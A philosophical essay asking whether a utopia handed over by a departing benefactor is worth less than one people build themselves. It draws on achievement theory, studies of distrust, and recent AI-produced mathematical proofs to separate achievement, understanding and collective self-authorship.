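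Weijers acknowledges that the reasons people write down may not be their real ones. A student who dislikes the idea of a fake life might mention breakdowns because they are easier to explain. Weijers and Unger (2017), in *Deconstructive Replication*, recommend using such reasons only to suggest a change to the story, then testing whether people answer the new version differently. By their count, at least 39 per cent of the first-year students' answers to Nozick's story were unfit for the story's purpose, compared with at least 23 per cent for Weijers's revised version.

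Training in philosophy doesn't seem to prevent these failures of imagination. Guido Löhr found failures of both kinds in 46 per cent of philosophers who chose reality and 39 per cent of non-philosophers who did, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy. The philosopher Ben Bramble argued that the machine could not supply the pleasures of friendship because artificial intelligence was too primitive, although Nozick had explicitly said that it could simulate loving someone and being loved.

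Readers can also accept the outline of a story and still doubt its stated outcome. Shou, Olney and colleagues (2020), in *Impact of uncertainty and ambiguous outcome phrasing on moral decision-making*, gave 84 people 18 dilemmas about killing one person to save five. Although the dilemmas stated what "will" happen, participants rated the rescue as completely certain in only about 14 per cent of cases. In the dilemma about pushing a man off a footbridge to stop a runaway trolley, they put the chance of saving the five at 68.5 per cent on average. People who were more confident of the rescue were also more willing to kill.

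Doubts that large would obscure the results of any test of authorship. Readers of a story about a gifted utopia who gave its guarantee even a 3 per cent chance of being false would be past the 1.8 per cent limit in the invented example. Shou and colleagues also found a partial remedy. In a second study, with 272 people, some versions described the outcomes as "100%" certain instead of saying that they "will" happen, and more people then chose to kill the one. In the footbridge case, the share rose from about 36 to 43 per cent. The number evidently reassured some of them, but the study did not measure how certain they had become.

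Weijers (2013), in *Intuitive Biases in Judgments about Thought Experiments*, offers an explanation for this stubbornness. Intuition quickly and unconsciously matches a new situation to similar ones from the past. Readers match a short, strange story to the nearest real experience, and so add details the story left out or even denied. Everyone who reads about a perfect machine has owned machines that broke. Since nobody has met a benefactor who handed over a whole civilisation and disappeared, a reader may think instead of a company whose free service became expensive once its customers relied on it. If he is right, telling readers to ignore the danger will not be enough, because they can't tell which memory is causing their unease.

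### Distrust as evidence about real gifts

One could defend these suspicious readers as sensible. Recipients of a real gift can't just assume that it is guaranteed, and people who asked what a generous stranger wanted have probably avoided many swindles. Vonasch calls suspicion of very generous offers "a valid response" in Scoop's *Sweet Deals of Extra Cash And Freebies Raise Suspicions, Canterbury-led Study Shows*. Weijers, who blames status quo bias for most refusals of Nozick's machine, agrees that it is risky to swap a familiar life for an unfamiliar one.

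I think this reply is correct about real gifts, and the arithmetic supports it. Someone who can't get the chance of betrayal below 2 per cent may have an excellent reason to turn down a real utopia, and it would be foolish to talk them out of it with a story in which betrayal is impossible. But their refusal is no evidence of whether a safe gift would be worth less than the same world built by people.

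Distrust is also a rather crude guide to which gifts are dangerous. The passengers in the flight experiment relaxed when they heard about the seats, though they had learned nothing about the aircraft's engines. A dishonest giver could win trust in the same way by supplying a plausible motive, while an honest one that could not explain itself would be turned away. It is reasonable to be wary of huge gifts in general, but how uneasy people feel about a particular gift is weak evidence of how risky it is.

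Someone who cannot believe the guarantee can still take the test if the story gives the world a long record of working instead. In this version, the giver switched itself off five hundred years ago. The water has run ever since, and no hidden flaw has appeared. People have had about as many bad harvests and foolish governments as people in the built world. They have also changed a great deal, so the question has to be about the world their ancestors received on the first day. A reader who still thinks that world was worth less than its twin can hardly be worried that it will fail.

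## Giving knowledge, tools or finished results

A giver who plans to leave can first provide knowledge, tools or finished results. Suppose a dormant parasite has infected everyone on Earth and will begin to kill in thirty years. The giver could explain the parasite's biology, leave behind a machine that makes the cure, or cure everyone overnight. In all three cases, everyone is cured before anyone falls ill, and the giver never returns. The thirty-year delay matters because if people were already dying, more would die with the slower gifts, and a reader might prefer the overnight cure only for that reason.

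People who are given the parasite's biology still have to do most of the work. Chemists must find a compound that kills the parasite without harming the patient, which will probably take many failed trials. Doctors must decide how much risk volunteers may take, and governments must choose between rival drugs, pay for factories and reach remote villages. All of this work requires the skills of present-day medicine.

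With the machine, people no longer have to do the chemistry. They still decide who gets treatment first and what to do about those who refuse it, and drivers, nurses and officials still have the hard job of reaching eight billion people. The overnight cure leaves people nothing to decide or do about the parasite, although they can still choose what to do with their good health.

Someone who dislikes gifts will probably dislike the overnight cure most and the biology least. This may be because the smaller gifts leave people more to achieve, or because being taught is different in kind from being served.

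### Difficulty, competence and the whole

Bradford (2016), in *Featured Philosop-her*, outlines her theory that an achievement is a difficult process that competently causes its product. Difficulty is relative to the person carrying out the process. Climbing Everest is an achievement and taking a helicopter to the summit is not, while tying a shoelace can be one for a man with one arm. Competence roughly means knowing what one is doing, though success may still depend a lot on luck. Bradford thinks the developers of penicillin, for example, deserve credit despite the luck involved.

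An achievement's product may be worthless, since there is nothing especially good about standing on top of a mountain. Bradford explains the value of achievement through perfectionism, the view that it is good to exercise characteristically human capacities. Effort exercises the will, and competence exercises reason. She also thinks an achievement is an organic unity, so exercising will and reason is worth more when both are directed at one product. According to a review of her book in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, doing one thing that takes willpower and then another that takes reasoning would not have the same value. A people who received the overnight cure could therefore not make up for the lost research by running marathons and then doing easy sums.

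By this account, people given the biology still have a great achievement ahead of them, those given the machine have a smaller one, and those given the overnight cure have none. Even people given the biology lose something, because they never work it out for themselves. The same review compares writing a dissertation with gaining the same knowledge from a magic pill, and argues that writing it has extra value.

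A laboratory might be halfway to its own cure when the giver arrives. Bradford says in *Failure* that people fail when they end up with the outcome they were trying to avoid. If a tornado stops a marathon just after the start, the runners have neither succeeded nor failed. The researchers are in a similar position. Their work may already count as an achievement if it was difficult and competent enough, but they have lost the chance to succeed.

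Thomas Hurka has a different way of measuring what people lose. In his part of Hurka and Tasioulas' *Games and the Good*, each goal that someone competently reaches is worth one unit, plus another unit for every goal reached as a means to it. Suppose curing everyone requires a drug and a way to deliver it. Finding the drug requires knowledge of the parasite and trials of compounds, and delivery requires clinics and nurses. The four basic goals are worth 1 unit each, the drug and its delivery are worth 3 each, and the cure is worth 7, which makes 17, compared with 7 for seven unconnected goals.

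| What people receive | Goals they still reach | Units |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 7 | 17 |
| The biology | 6 | 14 |
| The machine | 4 | 9 |
| The overnight cure | 0 | 0 |

The biology is only one of seven goals, but people lose 3 units if they are given it, because it also counted towards the drug and the cure. Hurka offers the model as an illustration, and applying it here means treating a whole people as a single agent. The model also leaves out choices such as whom to treat first, which may matter more to collective self-authorship than the number of steps.

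In that paper Hurka regards difficulty as good in itself. According to Joseph Moore's *Event Summary* (2024), Hurka moves away from this view in his later Uehiro Lectures and ranks achievements by generality. An achievement is more general when its goal involves more people and places, and when people reach more subsidiary goals on the way to it. Curing everyone on Earth would score very highly by this standard, even if the people who did it found it fairly easy.

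Hirji (2018), in *Not Always Worth the Effort*, also objects to the importance Bradford gives to effort. Hirji adapts an example from Virginia Woolf about two equally gifted poets in Elizabethan England. William has schooling and freedom and writes masterpieces, while his sister Judith, burdened with housework and a forced marriage, manages some middling sonnets. If Judith struggled harder than William, Bradford's theory implies that her achievement has more essential value than his, and more than it would have had if she had been free to write better poems. Bradford can reply that William's poems are more valuable in other ways, and that Judith's determination is impressive. Hirji thinks this reply overlooks Judith's lost chance to develop her talent as a poet.

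Hirji therefore drops the requirement that an achievement be difficult and instead requires it to test the limit of some valuable human capacity, such as creativity, reason or physical ability. A violinist who has practised for years can achieve something by playing a very difficult piece with ease. This change strengthens the case for the gift. A disease like malaria holds back many people who might have become poets or chemists, and the overnight cure would free them to develop their talents. The cure takes one great achievement away from medical researchers, but it may make many others possible for their patients.

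### Machines that do the work better

Chemists who live alongside the giver's machine know they will never match it. Lee Sedol, one of the world's best Go players, gave a similar reason for retiring in 2019, three years after he lost to the AI program AlphaGo. He said that even if he became the best player, there was "an entity that cannot be defeated". In *Human Achievement and Artificial Intelligence*, Karlan asks what AI had taken from players like Lee.

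Sedol could no longer hope to be the best Go player, human or machine, but Karlan doubts that this status was ever worth much. If the universe contained only five Go players, all of them bad, one would still be the greatest of all time, and it would hardly matter. Most of the value is in the games themselves. Similarly, Usain Bolt's sprinting is no less valuable because a fighter jet is faster.

Karlan also considers the worry that AI help will make human accomplishments too easy to count as achievements. He replies that people who are far from their natural limits can use better training to attempt harder things. Chess players have learnt new openings from computers, and the game has become more popular since computers surpassed human players. This reply seems right about chess, where people still play one another, but it is less reassuring about the parasite, because once the machine has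 made the cure there is no harder version of the problem to move on to.

Karlan takes this last possibility, which he calls displacement, more seriously. Predicting a protein's shape required great skill until the AI system AlphaFold could do it accurately. People can still acquire the skill, but universities paid for it because biologists needed it, and they may now stop. Karlan worries most about inequality, since the people who can afford the best AI tools will be able to achieve the most. A giver could avoid that problem by handing everyone the same tools.

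John Danaher and Sven Nyholm described an "achievement gap" in automated workplaces. Workers who once helped to build a car may end up maintaining the machines that build it, or following the machines' instructions, and can take less credit for the result. Karlan points out that keeping a complicated machine running might be an achievement too. Scripter, in *The achievement gap thesis reconsidered*, distinguishes the weak claim that automation may open such gaps from the strong claim that it reduces opportunities for achievement overall. The giver's machine opens a gap for chemists, but whether it reduces people's opportunities for achievement overall depends on what the chemists do next.

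On the day a gifted utopia and a built one match, they offer people exactly the same opportunities for achievement, so displacement cannot be a reason to prefer the built one. People in the built world have also run out of diseases to cure. When human beings eradicated smallpox, they ensured that nobody could ever eradicate it again. If achievement makes the built world better, it must be the achievement in that world's past.

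### Fleming and the alien

Perhaps people want humanity to have been the first to find the cure. The philosopher Harvey Lederman grew up thinking of discoveries as the grand prizes of life, but has since changed his mind. In *ChatGPT and the Meaning of Life*, he imagines we learn that an alien discovered penicillin thousands of years before Alexander Fleming. We would not think Fleming's life had gone any worse, since it was still Fleming who spared human beings a great deal of suffering. Lederman concludes that discoveries matter because of what they bring about, including the lives saved and the discoverer's own joy and understanding.

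The example is convincing about priority, but the conclusion goes too far. The alien never told Fleming anything, so he still found penicillin by himself. Suppose instead that the alien had left him a note explaining which mould to grow and why it worked. Fleming shows everyone the note, follows it and saves just as many lives. He deserves thanks, and he may understand penicillin as well as in the original example and be just as happy. Yet most people would probably say that he had accomplished less. A gifted utopia is more like this case than Lederman's, because others have done the recipients' work for them rather than merely reached the same result first.

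The original story is useful to someone who values collective self-authorship. If people in the built world learned that a distant civilisation had cured malaria long before they did, their history would be no less their own, because people can author their world without being the first to make one like it.

Fleming also did only part of the work. He noticed the mould's effect in 1928, and a team in Oxford turned penicillin into a usable drug more than ten years later. If an alien had explained the mould to Fleming, the Oxford team would still have had nearly all of its work to do.

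### Being taught and being served

We don't usually think less of a surgeon for having learnt anatomy from a book. Bradford's competence condition helps to explain why being taught might be different in kind from being given finished results. Karlan reports that, in Bradford's book, people cause something competently when they have enough justified true beliefs about it. If the chemists can follow the giver's biology, it becomes part of what they know, and when they find a drug, their own competence has produced it. They don't acquire the competence of a machine that makes the pills for them. Hurka's lectures similarly require that an achiever's competence explain the success. A nurse's competence explains why patients received the machine's pills, but not why the pills work.

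However, teaching people can leave them as little to do as serving them. The giver's biology might be so complete that the drug's name and recipe appear on page 900. A reader of that page would know everything the chemists in the other story knew without having discovered any of it. The comparison between the biology and the machine is therefore unfair, because the two gifts also leave people different amounts of work.

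To correct this, imagine that one people learns the biology and spends twenty years finding a drug. Another people gets the machine but can't reach half its villages, and spends twenty equally difficult years building roads and clinics. On Bradford's account, the two have achieved about the same amount. Someone might still prefer to have learnt the biology because it would help with the next disease, so we should also stipulate that there won't be another disease.

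Without that advantage, it is hard to see why the first group should be better off. The road builders may even have done more to shape their common life, since where a country puts its roads and clinics affects almost everything else that happens there. Teaching seems different in kind from giving a finished product when we ask who deserves credit for the drug. But collective self-authorship probably depends more on how much people still have to decide and how important those decisions are.

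### Paying more for one's own work

People's feelings about their own work are a poor guide to how much value the work adds. In *The IKEA effect*, Norton, Mochon and Ariely (2012) had people assemble storage boxes, fold origami and build Lego sets. In the first experiment, people who had assembled a box bid an average of 78 cents for it, while people who had inspected an identical, already assembled box bid 48 cents (Info Nexus, *The IKEA Effect*). That is a premium of 63 per cent, but the true figure could be quite different because there were only 52 participants (Coglode, *We'll pay disproportionately more for something we've helped create*).

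The origami produced a bigger gap. People who had folded the figures bid 23 cents on average, and others bid 5 cents, according to the website Alfred. The folders valued their amateurish work about as highly as experts' work and expected others to agree. The premium disappeared when people destroyed what they had built or failed to finish it. In *Bolstering and Restoring Feelings of Competence via the IKEA Effect*, Mochon, Norton and Ariely link the effect to the feeling of competence that comes from making something.

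The boxes were identical, so the extra 30 cents can only reflect their history. Even if history can add value, the builders were not paying for an achievement on Bradford's account, because assembling a box takes about ten minutes and is not difficult. People who feel this way about a cardboard box would surely feel it about a civilisation, whether or not building it had any value of its own.

The effect does not show that building adds nothing. A child who overrates her first drawing may still have achieved something by finishing it. It also does not easily explain why someone who reads about the two utopias prefers the built one, since the reader made neither. For the effect to explain this preference, readers would have to take pride in the work of imaginary strangers because those strangers are human. That is possible, but none of these experiments tested it.

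### Artificial projects

People who have nothing left to cure can find other difficult things to do. The philosopher Bernard Suits imagined a utopia where people only have to snap their fingers to get whatever they want. In the New Statesman's (2019) account, they eventually go back to building houses by hand because it takes skill. Suits defined playing a game as "the voluntary attempt to overcome unnecessary obstacles", and thought that games in this broad sense would fill people's lives in utopia. Lederman prefers to call them artificial projects, since they include things like polar expeditions. He notes that Danaher uses the idea to defend a future without work.

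*Deep Utopia* (Hammerton, 2024) reviews Nick Bostrom's book of the same name, which considers a more extreme future. In this future, AI can do almost everything better than people, and even exercise and study are unnecessary because tiny robots keep bodies fit and machines put new skills straight into the brain. Bostrom suggests AI could still design absorbing challenges for people, which he calls artificial purpose. He also thinks pleasure and beauty might make up for any lost meaning. In *Meaning after an AI eucatastrophe*, Chapman (2026) is more optimistic still and expects new sources of meaning to replace the old ones, as they always have.

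The usual complaint about artificial projects is that they no longer shape the world. On his blog, Philosophical Disquisitions (2018), Danaher writes of the games in Suits's utopia that "nothing of value hinges on success". Bostrom acknowledges a similar problem with the philosopher Thaddeus Metz's theory that a meaningful life has to produce something of value. He answers that people could also find meaning by loving and appreciating the good things around them. This may well be enough for a meaningful life, but people don't help to make their world just by loving it.

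Hurka argues in his earlier paper that the players could go through all the procedures of a modern hospital as a game, but if a button cures every disease, their work lacks the further value of actually curing someone. In his later lectures he seems to withdraw some of this, suggesting that a good goal may add nothing to an achievement as such. Even in the earlier paper, he thinks a utopia of games could be better on balance than a world with real diseases to fight. Moore similarly thought that compassion is at its best when someone is really suffering, but that is no reason to keep people in pain. Lederman agrees that the end of needed work would be a real loss, but thinks it narcissistic to mourn the end of disease because one can no longer be a hero.

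Hurka's argument also causes trouble for people who turn down a gift so that they can build the same thing themselves. A farmer who owns a harvester but harvests by hand for the challenge is playing a game, while a farmer who cannot afford a machine is not. A people that refused the cure so that its own chemists could look for one would be like the farmer who owns the harvester, except that patients would bear the risk. Tasioulas (2024), in *Why AI could transform all jobs into BS*, predicts that people will feel their jobs are pointless if the jobs survive only because someone is holding AI back. The chemists would eventually produce a real cure of their own. But they would not have produced a good that would otherwise not exist, and Hurka thought game players lacked this too. If the chemists' authorship has value, it must be for some other reason.

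Artificial projects can also help separate authorship from achievement. Suppose that after the overnight cure, a group of chemists shut themselves away with samples of the parasite and no information from the giver, and rediscover the drug after twenty years. Their work is as difficult and competent as it would have been without the gift, so it meets every requirement of Bradford's account of achievement, even though nobody's health depends on them.

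Now suppose that people discover another inhabited planet with its own parasite, and cure its inhabitants after twenty years of research. This time a great deal depends on the research succeeding, although the inhabitants might complain that the cure was a gift. A reader who thinks this achievement makes up for everything humanity lost by receiving its own gift was probably regretting a missed chance to do something difficult and useful. A reader who thinks something is still missing on Earth cannot mean achievement in general, and may well mean people's part in making their own world.

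## Gifts people understand and gifts they do not

Someone who dislikes the overnight cure may also be bothered that nobody can say how it worked. Suppose the giver eliminates the parasite with a single pill that everyone takes. We can imagine four versions of this story that differ only in what people know about the pill. In the first, they take it on the giver's word. In the second, they test it on volunteers first and confirm that it works, but no chemist can discover why. In the third, the giver explains the mechanism to a dozen biochemists, who follow every step. In the fourth, the explanation is simple enough for every fifteen-year-old to learn at school.

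A pill that no human can explain is an opaque gift, even if it has been tested. Testing addresses distrust, so someone who would refuse the pill untested but has no complaint once it is tested was probably afraid of poison. Anyone still dissatisfied wants something that more trials could not provide. An explanation would also have practical uses, since chemists who understood the pill could alter it if the parasite changed, so the story needs a parasite that never changes.

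### Knowing that something is true and understanding why

The philosopher Duncan Pritchard imagines a child whose father tells him that faulty wiring burned down their house. The child knows why the house burned down but doesn't understand why, because he has no idea how wiring could start a fire. People with the tested pill know less than the child, because they know only that it works. If the giver told them that the pill blocks an enzyme, they would be in the child's position.

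In *The Value of Knowledge and the Pursuit of Understanding* (2003), Jonathan Kvanvig argues that understanding has a value that knowledge lacks. He starts from a puzzle in Plato's *Meno*, where a traveller with a true belief about the road to Larissa gets there just as well as one who knows the way. Most philosophers think a belief that is true by luck isn't knowledge, but Kvanvig doubts that excluding luck makes a belief any more valuable. He thinks someone can understand a subject even if their beliefs about it are true by luck. Suppose someone reads a history of the Comanche that happens to be accurate, and can then answer any question about why the Comanche dominated the southern plains. Even if luck prevents this reader from knowing the answers, Kvanvig thinks they understand the subject because they grasp how the facts fit together and explain one another, and he values that grasp.

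Pritchard argues that understanding is an achievement of the mind, and that achievements have final value. A tourist who asks a stranger for directions gains knowledge, but most of the credit belongs to the stranger. Nobody can receive understanding so passively, because even when a teacher supplies the explanation, the pupil has to put it together. On this view, the fifteen-year-olds who learn how the pill works have accomplished something, even though the cure itself was a gift.

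This makes it hard to tell whether a reader who prefers the explained pill values understanding or just likes people having something difficult to do. One could ask the reader to imagine an explanation so clear that everyone grasps it at once. If the reader still prefers the explained pill, the preference is not due to the effort of understanding it.

Alison Hills argues that understanding why something is true consists of several abilities, such as following an explanation, putting it in one's own words and applying it to a new case. Hills is especially interested in morality. Someone might know that eating meat is wrong only because a reliable friend told her. She can do the right thing, but she can't justify it to anyone else, and she doesn't do it for the reasons that make it right.

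Hills's argument applies most directly to how a people shapes its institutions. Suppose the giver's constitution is perfectly just, but nobody can say why any of its clauses is just. Citizens could obey it, but they would have no answer for a neighbour who wanted to repeal a clause, and judges would struggle with any case the text did not foresee. This defect is serious, but it lies in what citizens understand now, so people who wrote their own constitution could suffer from it too if they had forgotten their reasons.

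Sceptics reply that understanding is just more knowledge. Stephen Grimm argues that it is knowledge of causes, and that luck can spoil it as it can other knowledge. Kareem Khalifa measures understanding by how close it comes to a scientist's knowledge of an explanation. If they are right, people with the opaque pill lack some facts about enzymes, but people lack countless facts without being worse off. A sceptic can add that understanding mostly seems valuable because it helps people repair things and notice mistakes, and nobody in the pill story needs to do either.

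This reply is more convincing about what understanding is than about what it is worth. Knowing why a parasite kills people could be worth more for its own sake than knowing how many blades of grass are in a field, even if both are only knowledge. But the sceptic is right that practical benefits are easy to mistake for intrinsic value, and few real cases let us set those benefits aside.

### Certainty without insight

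Mathematics comes close, because a computer can now check a proof that no human has understood. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge of Anthropic announced that the company's models had proved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859. The conjecture implies that the number of primes up to *n* never differs from a simple estimate by much more than the square root of *n*. The proof consists of 17.4 million lines of Lean, a language for writing proofs that a computer can check. Romero (2026), in *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything*, reports that the proof passed several independent checks, but that Alpöge's attempt at a readable version ran to more than 250,000 pages, which he called an "unreadable travesty of slop".

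Mathematicians therefore know that the hypothesis is true but have almost no idea why. In *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026) predicts that they will be satisfied only once they can reconstruct the ideas for themselves, which will probably take years. He also notes that nobody has had to retract an AI result that came with a Lean certificate, while several without one have failed. Checking a proof evidently gives people much better reason to believe it without helping them understand it.

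Insight can also come without a written proof. In *The fall of the theorem economy*, Bessis (2026) describes his best theorem, which came to him one morning before a conference talk. The proof seemed obvious to him, but he only had time to mention the result at the bottom of his last slide, and he never wrote the proof down.

The AI proof of a weaker statement, the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, is more like the pill that a dozen biochemists can explain. According to Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026), human experts have worked through it. Aaronson says this weaker result already has most of the consequences for number theory that the full hypothesis would have. One could therefore ask mathematicians whether, if they had to forget one, they would keep the stronger theorem that nobody understands or the weaker one that some people do. Anyone who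 chose the weaker theorem would give up some truth for understanding.

The complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz had spent years working towards a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which implies that for many problems even a slightly better approximation than the standard one is hard to compute. In October 2026 OpenAI released 372 results, including an AI proof of the conjecture with a Lean certificate. *The Mathocalypse* (Aaronson, 2026) quotes the messages that Moshkovitz, Aaronson's wife, sent him that night. She found the paper impossible to read without help from an AI, which had to piece together one basic claim from statements scattered throughout the paper. She still suspected that a more natural proof might exist, and thought there was a lot "to learn from the aliens".

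If mathematicians wanted only to know which statements are true, Moshkovitz could have stopped reading when she saw the certificate. Her reaction suggests that they also value understanding, though people can value something with no value of its own, as Langton's example of the teddy bear showed. Her reaction is also easy to confuse with another kind of loss. Quanta Magazine's *Is AI the End of Math As We Know It?* (2026) quotes Aaronson as saying that he never expects to be "actually needed to prove" a theorem again. A clear explanation of every AI proof would solve Moshkovitz's problem but not Aaronson's.

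The mathematician Henry Cohn (2026), in *The technical debt of AI-generated mathematics*, doubts that we can separate understanding from usefulness. In his view, people who lack crucial understanding can't work out what they need to know, so they can't just ask mathematicians for answers and ignore the reasons. If Cohn is right, a world with opaque gifts and a world with explained ones could be equally well off on the day the gifts arrive. They would not stay equal, because people in the opaque world would ask worse questions, so the comparison has to be about that first day.

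It also works much better for theorems than for constitutions. In the slides for *Math 2.0* (Tao, 2026), the mathematician Terence Tao points out that mathematics is unusual among disciplines because people can verify proofs objectively. Lean can confirm that 17.4 million lines establish the Riemann hypothesis because people had already stated the hypothesis exactly. Nobody has defined a good society precisely enough for a computer to check a constitution against the definition. People could verify an opaque constitution only by living under it for a long time, and by then they would probably understand much of it.

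### Digesting the Jacobian counterexample

People can come to understand a result better long after they are sure it is true. The Jacobian conjecture concerns maps, built from polynomials, that send each point of a space to another point. According to the conjecture, any such map that can be undone near every point can be undone everywhere. In July 2026, work by the AI model Claude Fable led to a map in three dimensions that refutes the conjecture. The map sends three different points to the same place, so knowing where a point ended up is not always enough to tell where it started. *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture* (Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz, 2026) confirmed the map with a second proof-checking program, in an entry dated the day of the announcement.

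A person can check the map with a brief calculation, but the calculation makes the map look like a miracle. Tao counts 1,299 coefficients that all have to cancel, while each of the map's three polynomials has at most 120 to adjust. Other mathematicians soon found a geometric explanation, which Tao rewrote using as little advanced algebraic geometry as he could in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026), on his blog What's new.

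The cubic (x − 1)(x − 2)(x − 3) can be written as a linear polynomial times a quadratic one in three ways, because any of the three factors could be the linear one. A map that multiplies linear polynomials by quadratic ones therefore sends three pairs to the same cubic, so it cannot be undone everywhere.

Multiplying a linear factor by a quadratic one to get a cubic can still be undone locally. If the cubic changes slightly, its roots move slightly, so someone who knew which root belonged to the linear factor can still recognise it. This works as long as the two factors never share a root. Tao imposes a condition that ensures this and also fixes the scale of each factor, which would otherwise be ambiguous.

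The remaining step is to choose a three-dimensional slice of these pairs that is equivalent to ordinary three-dimensional space. Tao shows by calculation that one kind of slice works, but says he has no completely satisfactory geometric explanation for it. Zepeda-Rodriguez, Kreinovich and Nguyen took a different approach in *Jacobian Conjecture*, and could explain which combinations of variables appear in the map, but not the numbers in front of them. Mathematicians were certain of the counterexample within a day and have gradually come to understand it better since then.

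### Simplifying the 3SUM algorithm

The 3SUM problem asks whether any three numbers in a list of *n* add up to zero. The textbook method takes about *n*² steps, and many computer scientists assumed that no method could do much better. While working on a question about cryptography, in a session with no human input, an internal Anthropic model found one that does. Anthropic gave the algorithm to two experts, who rewrote it as *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP* (Alman and Vassilevska Williams, 2026). The algorithm takes about *n* to the power 1.9992 steps. For a billion numbers, that saves less than 2 per cent of the *n*² steps, and the hidden constants are enormous according to the paper, so hardly anyone will want it for its speed.

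The central trick is a way to multiply two large tables of numbers when one needs only some entries of the answer. A known fast method calculates every entry by branching into many smaller multiplications. The new algorithm follows only the branches needed for the wanted entries. Alman and Vassilevska Williams had tried something similar with other algebraic identities and failed. They show that it works with an identity Arnold Schönhage published in 1981, because the wanted entries share so many branches that the algorithm can skip most of the others.

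Alman and Vassilevska Williams kept essentially the same algorithm but presented it differently, and avoided specialist language so that non-experts could follow it. They replaced the model's own method of connecting it to 3SUM with connections that researchers already knew. Those connections showed that a fast algorithm for one problem would give a fast algorithm for another, and researchers had usually offered them as evidence that neither existed. Now they spread the improvement to dozens of problems. Alman and Vassilevska Williams also derived a version that answers queries one at a time, which refuted three more conjectures in some cases, and deliberately left out slightly faster algorithms that were much more complicated. Anthropic's models checked the main results in Lean only after the paper was finished, so in this case human understanding came before the certificate.

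Both examples mix understanding with authorship. Tao's readers have an explanation that people wrote, and the 3SUM result is intelligible largely because of decades of human work. Someone who thinks these results are better because people have digested them may be glad that people understand them or that people contributed to them. To find out which, we would have to imagine that the AI had written Tao's post word for word.

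### Why STOC wants authors on video

The Symposium on Theory of Computing (STOC), a leading conference in theoretical computer science, has made human understanding a condition of entry for 2027. Its *Explaining the New Policies* says that AI has made it much easier to write papers that solve important open problems without understanding the problems or why anyone cares about them. The organisers expected up to 1,600 submissions, about twice as many as in each of the previous two years, and received 1,665.

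Every author must be human, and nobody may appear on more than five papers. Each paper also needs a video of 20 to 30 minutes in which at least one author, visible on screen, explains the main ideas and difficulties. According to STOC's *Author Video Instructions*, authors may use AI to prepare the slides but must give the talk themselves. Reviewers don't have to watch the video, but they may reject a paper solely because the talk is poor. It would be hard to make such a video about the 17.4 million lines that prove the Riemann hypothesis.

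STOC's organisers have mainly practical reasons for the rule, so it does not show that they think understanding has final value. A conference is a place to meet, and a talk is little use if the speaker can't answer basic questions about it. The organisers also hope to limit the number of mediocre papers. The rule requires only that one author can explain the paper, not that many people understand it.

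### Phones, anaesthetics and the expert who can explain

Most people cannot explain how their phones or vaccines work, and this doesn't seem to trouble them. If this ignorance is harmless, it is hard to see why a gift they do not understand should be worse than a phone.

Probably nobody understands a whole phone. One engineer understands the radio and another the glass, so the usual reply, that some human can explain the phone, is only loosely true. People also rely on things that no one can fully explain. Doctors have used general anaesthetics since the 1840s, and scientists still disagree about how they make people unconscious. Few patients would refuse an operation for that reason, so people already accept some things that have been tested but that nobody fully understands.

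A defender of understanding could answer that anaesthetics are an exception in a world that people mostly understand, and that a world where everything was like this would be much worse. That may well be right. One drug that nobody can explain leaves a small gap in medicine, but if nobody could explain any drug, there would be no medical science, only a list of pills. The loss might grow faster than the number of unexplained things, so a reader's comfort with one unexplained drug is weak evidence that a civilisation nobody understands would be acceptable.

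An expert's understanding normally helps everyone else because experts can mend things and expose frauds, but in the story of the pill nothing needs mending and nobody is lying. If the only biochemist who understood the pill were a hermit who never spoke to anyone, humanity would hardly seem better off than if nobody understood it. The case looks different if she would teach anyone who asked, even if few people ever did. Perhaps people feel reassured about phones because they could learn how one works if they wanted to.

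### Things people made without understanding them

Authorship and understanding can come apart in both directions.

| | Some people understand it | Nobody fully understands it |
|---|---|---|
| People made it | A written constitution | A language or a market |
| Someone else gave it | A theory with a clear textbook | A pill no chemist can explain |

English speakers made their language over many centuries without anyone designing it. Children use its grammar correctly long before they can state its rules, and linguists still argue about some of them. Markets are similar. Friedrich Hayek observed in 1945 that when tin becomes scarce, its price rises and people worldwide use less of it, though hardly any of them know why it became scarce. Nobody thinks English belongs any less to its speakers because they can't explain it.

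English is a slightly awkward example, because its speakers shaped it through many small choices, none of them aimed at the result, rather than choosing it as a people chooses a constitution. On Bradford's account, English is probably not an achievement, since nobody competently caused it. But it still seems to be the work of its speakers in some important sense, which suggests that a people can shape its world without fully understanding what it has made.

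In the opposite case, people completely understand the theory they are given. Suppose the giver leaves a physics textbook so clear that every adult understands it as well as physicists now understand Newton's laws, although no human discovered any of it. If a reader thinks this removes everything that was wrong with the given world, the complaint was that people didn't understand what they were given. If something still seems missing, it can't be understanding. Even if Fleming had perfectly understood the alien's note about penicillin, he would still have been following someone else's note.

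An opaque gift seems more troubling than an opaque language, and distrust may be part of the reason. A language has no aims, but a giver could be hiding something in a pill that nobody understands. If the giver were gone and the pill had produced good results for five hundred years, most of that suspicion would disappear. If the pill still seemed worse than the language, that might be because people know roughly where English came from, even though they can't explain how it works. They can read old letters and see how the words changed. People who receive an opaque gift may know nothing about how anyone developed it.

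### Feeling part of work one can't follow

Lederman's deepest worry about AI is also about understanding. He takes it from Douglas Hofstadter, who fears that even a gentle superintelligence would be as incomprehensible to people as people are to cockroaches. Lederman calls his own research a little backwater, and he can't follow all the details of the best thinkers' work. But he understands enough to feel that he has a small part in humanity's joint effort to gain knowledge, make art and improve the world. He expects he would not understand the AIs' work well enough to feel part of it.

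He thinks love, friendship and new works of art could more than make up for what people lose in such a future, so he doesn't conclude that it would be bad overall. His worry applies mainly to a giver that stays and keeps working. If the giver has left, the great projects of the day are immediately human projects again, however strange the world it left behind.

Understanding a project is neither necessary nor sufficient for being part of it. Astronomers who intercepted another civilisation's physics journals might follow every article without having a share in the work. A labourer who carried stone for a medieval cathedral could feel part of building it without being able to read the plans. Lederman did not contribute to most of the human projects he feels part of, so something besides contributing and understanding must connect him to them. The obvious candidate is that other humans are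 doing the work.

One could test this by imagining a built world in which human specialists have advanced so far that Lederman can't follow any of them, leaving aside whether people could enhance their minds to keep up. If he would feel as lost there as among the AIs, his complaint is about incomprehension, and it applies to a built world as much as to a gift. If he would still feel part of what the specialists were doing, because they were his own people, then he was relying on understanding less than he thought.

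## Enhanced minds and whether their achievements count

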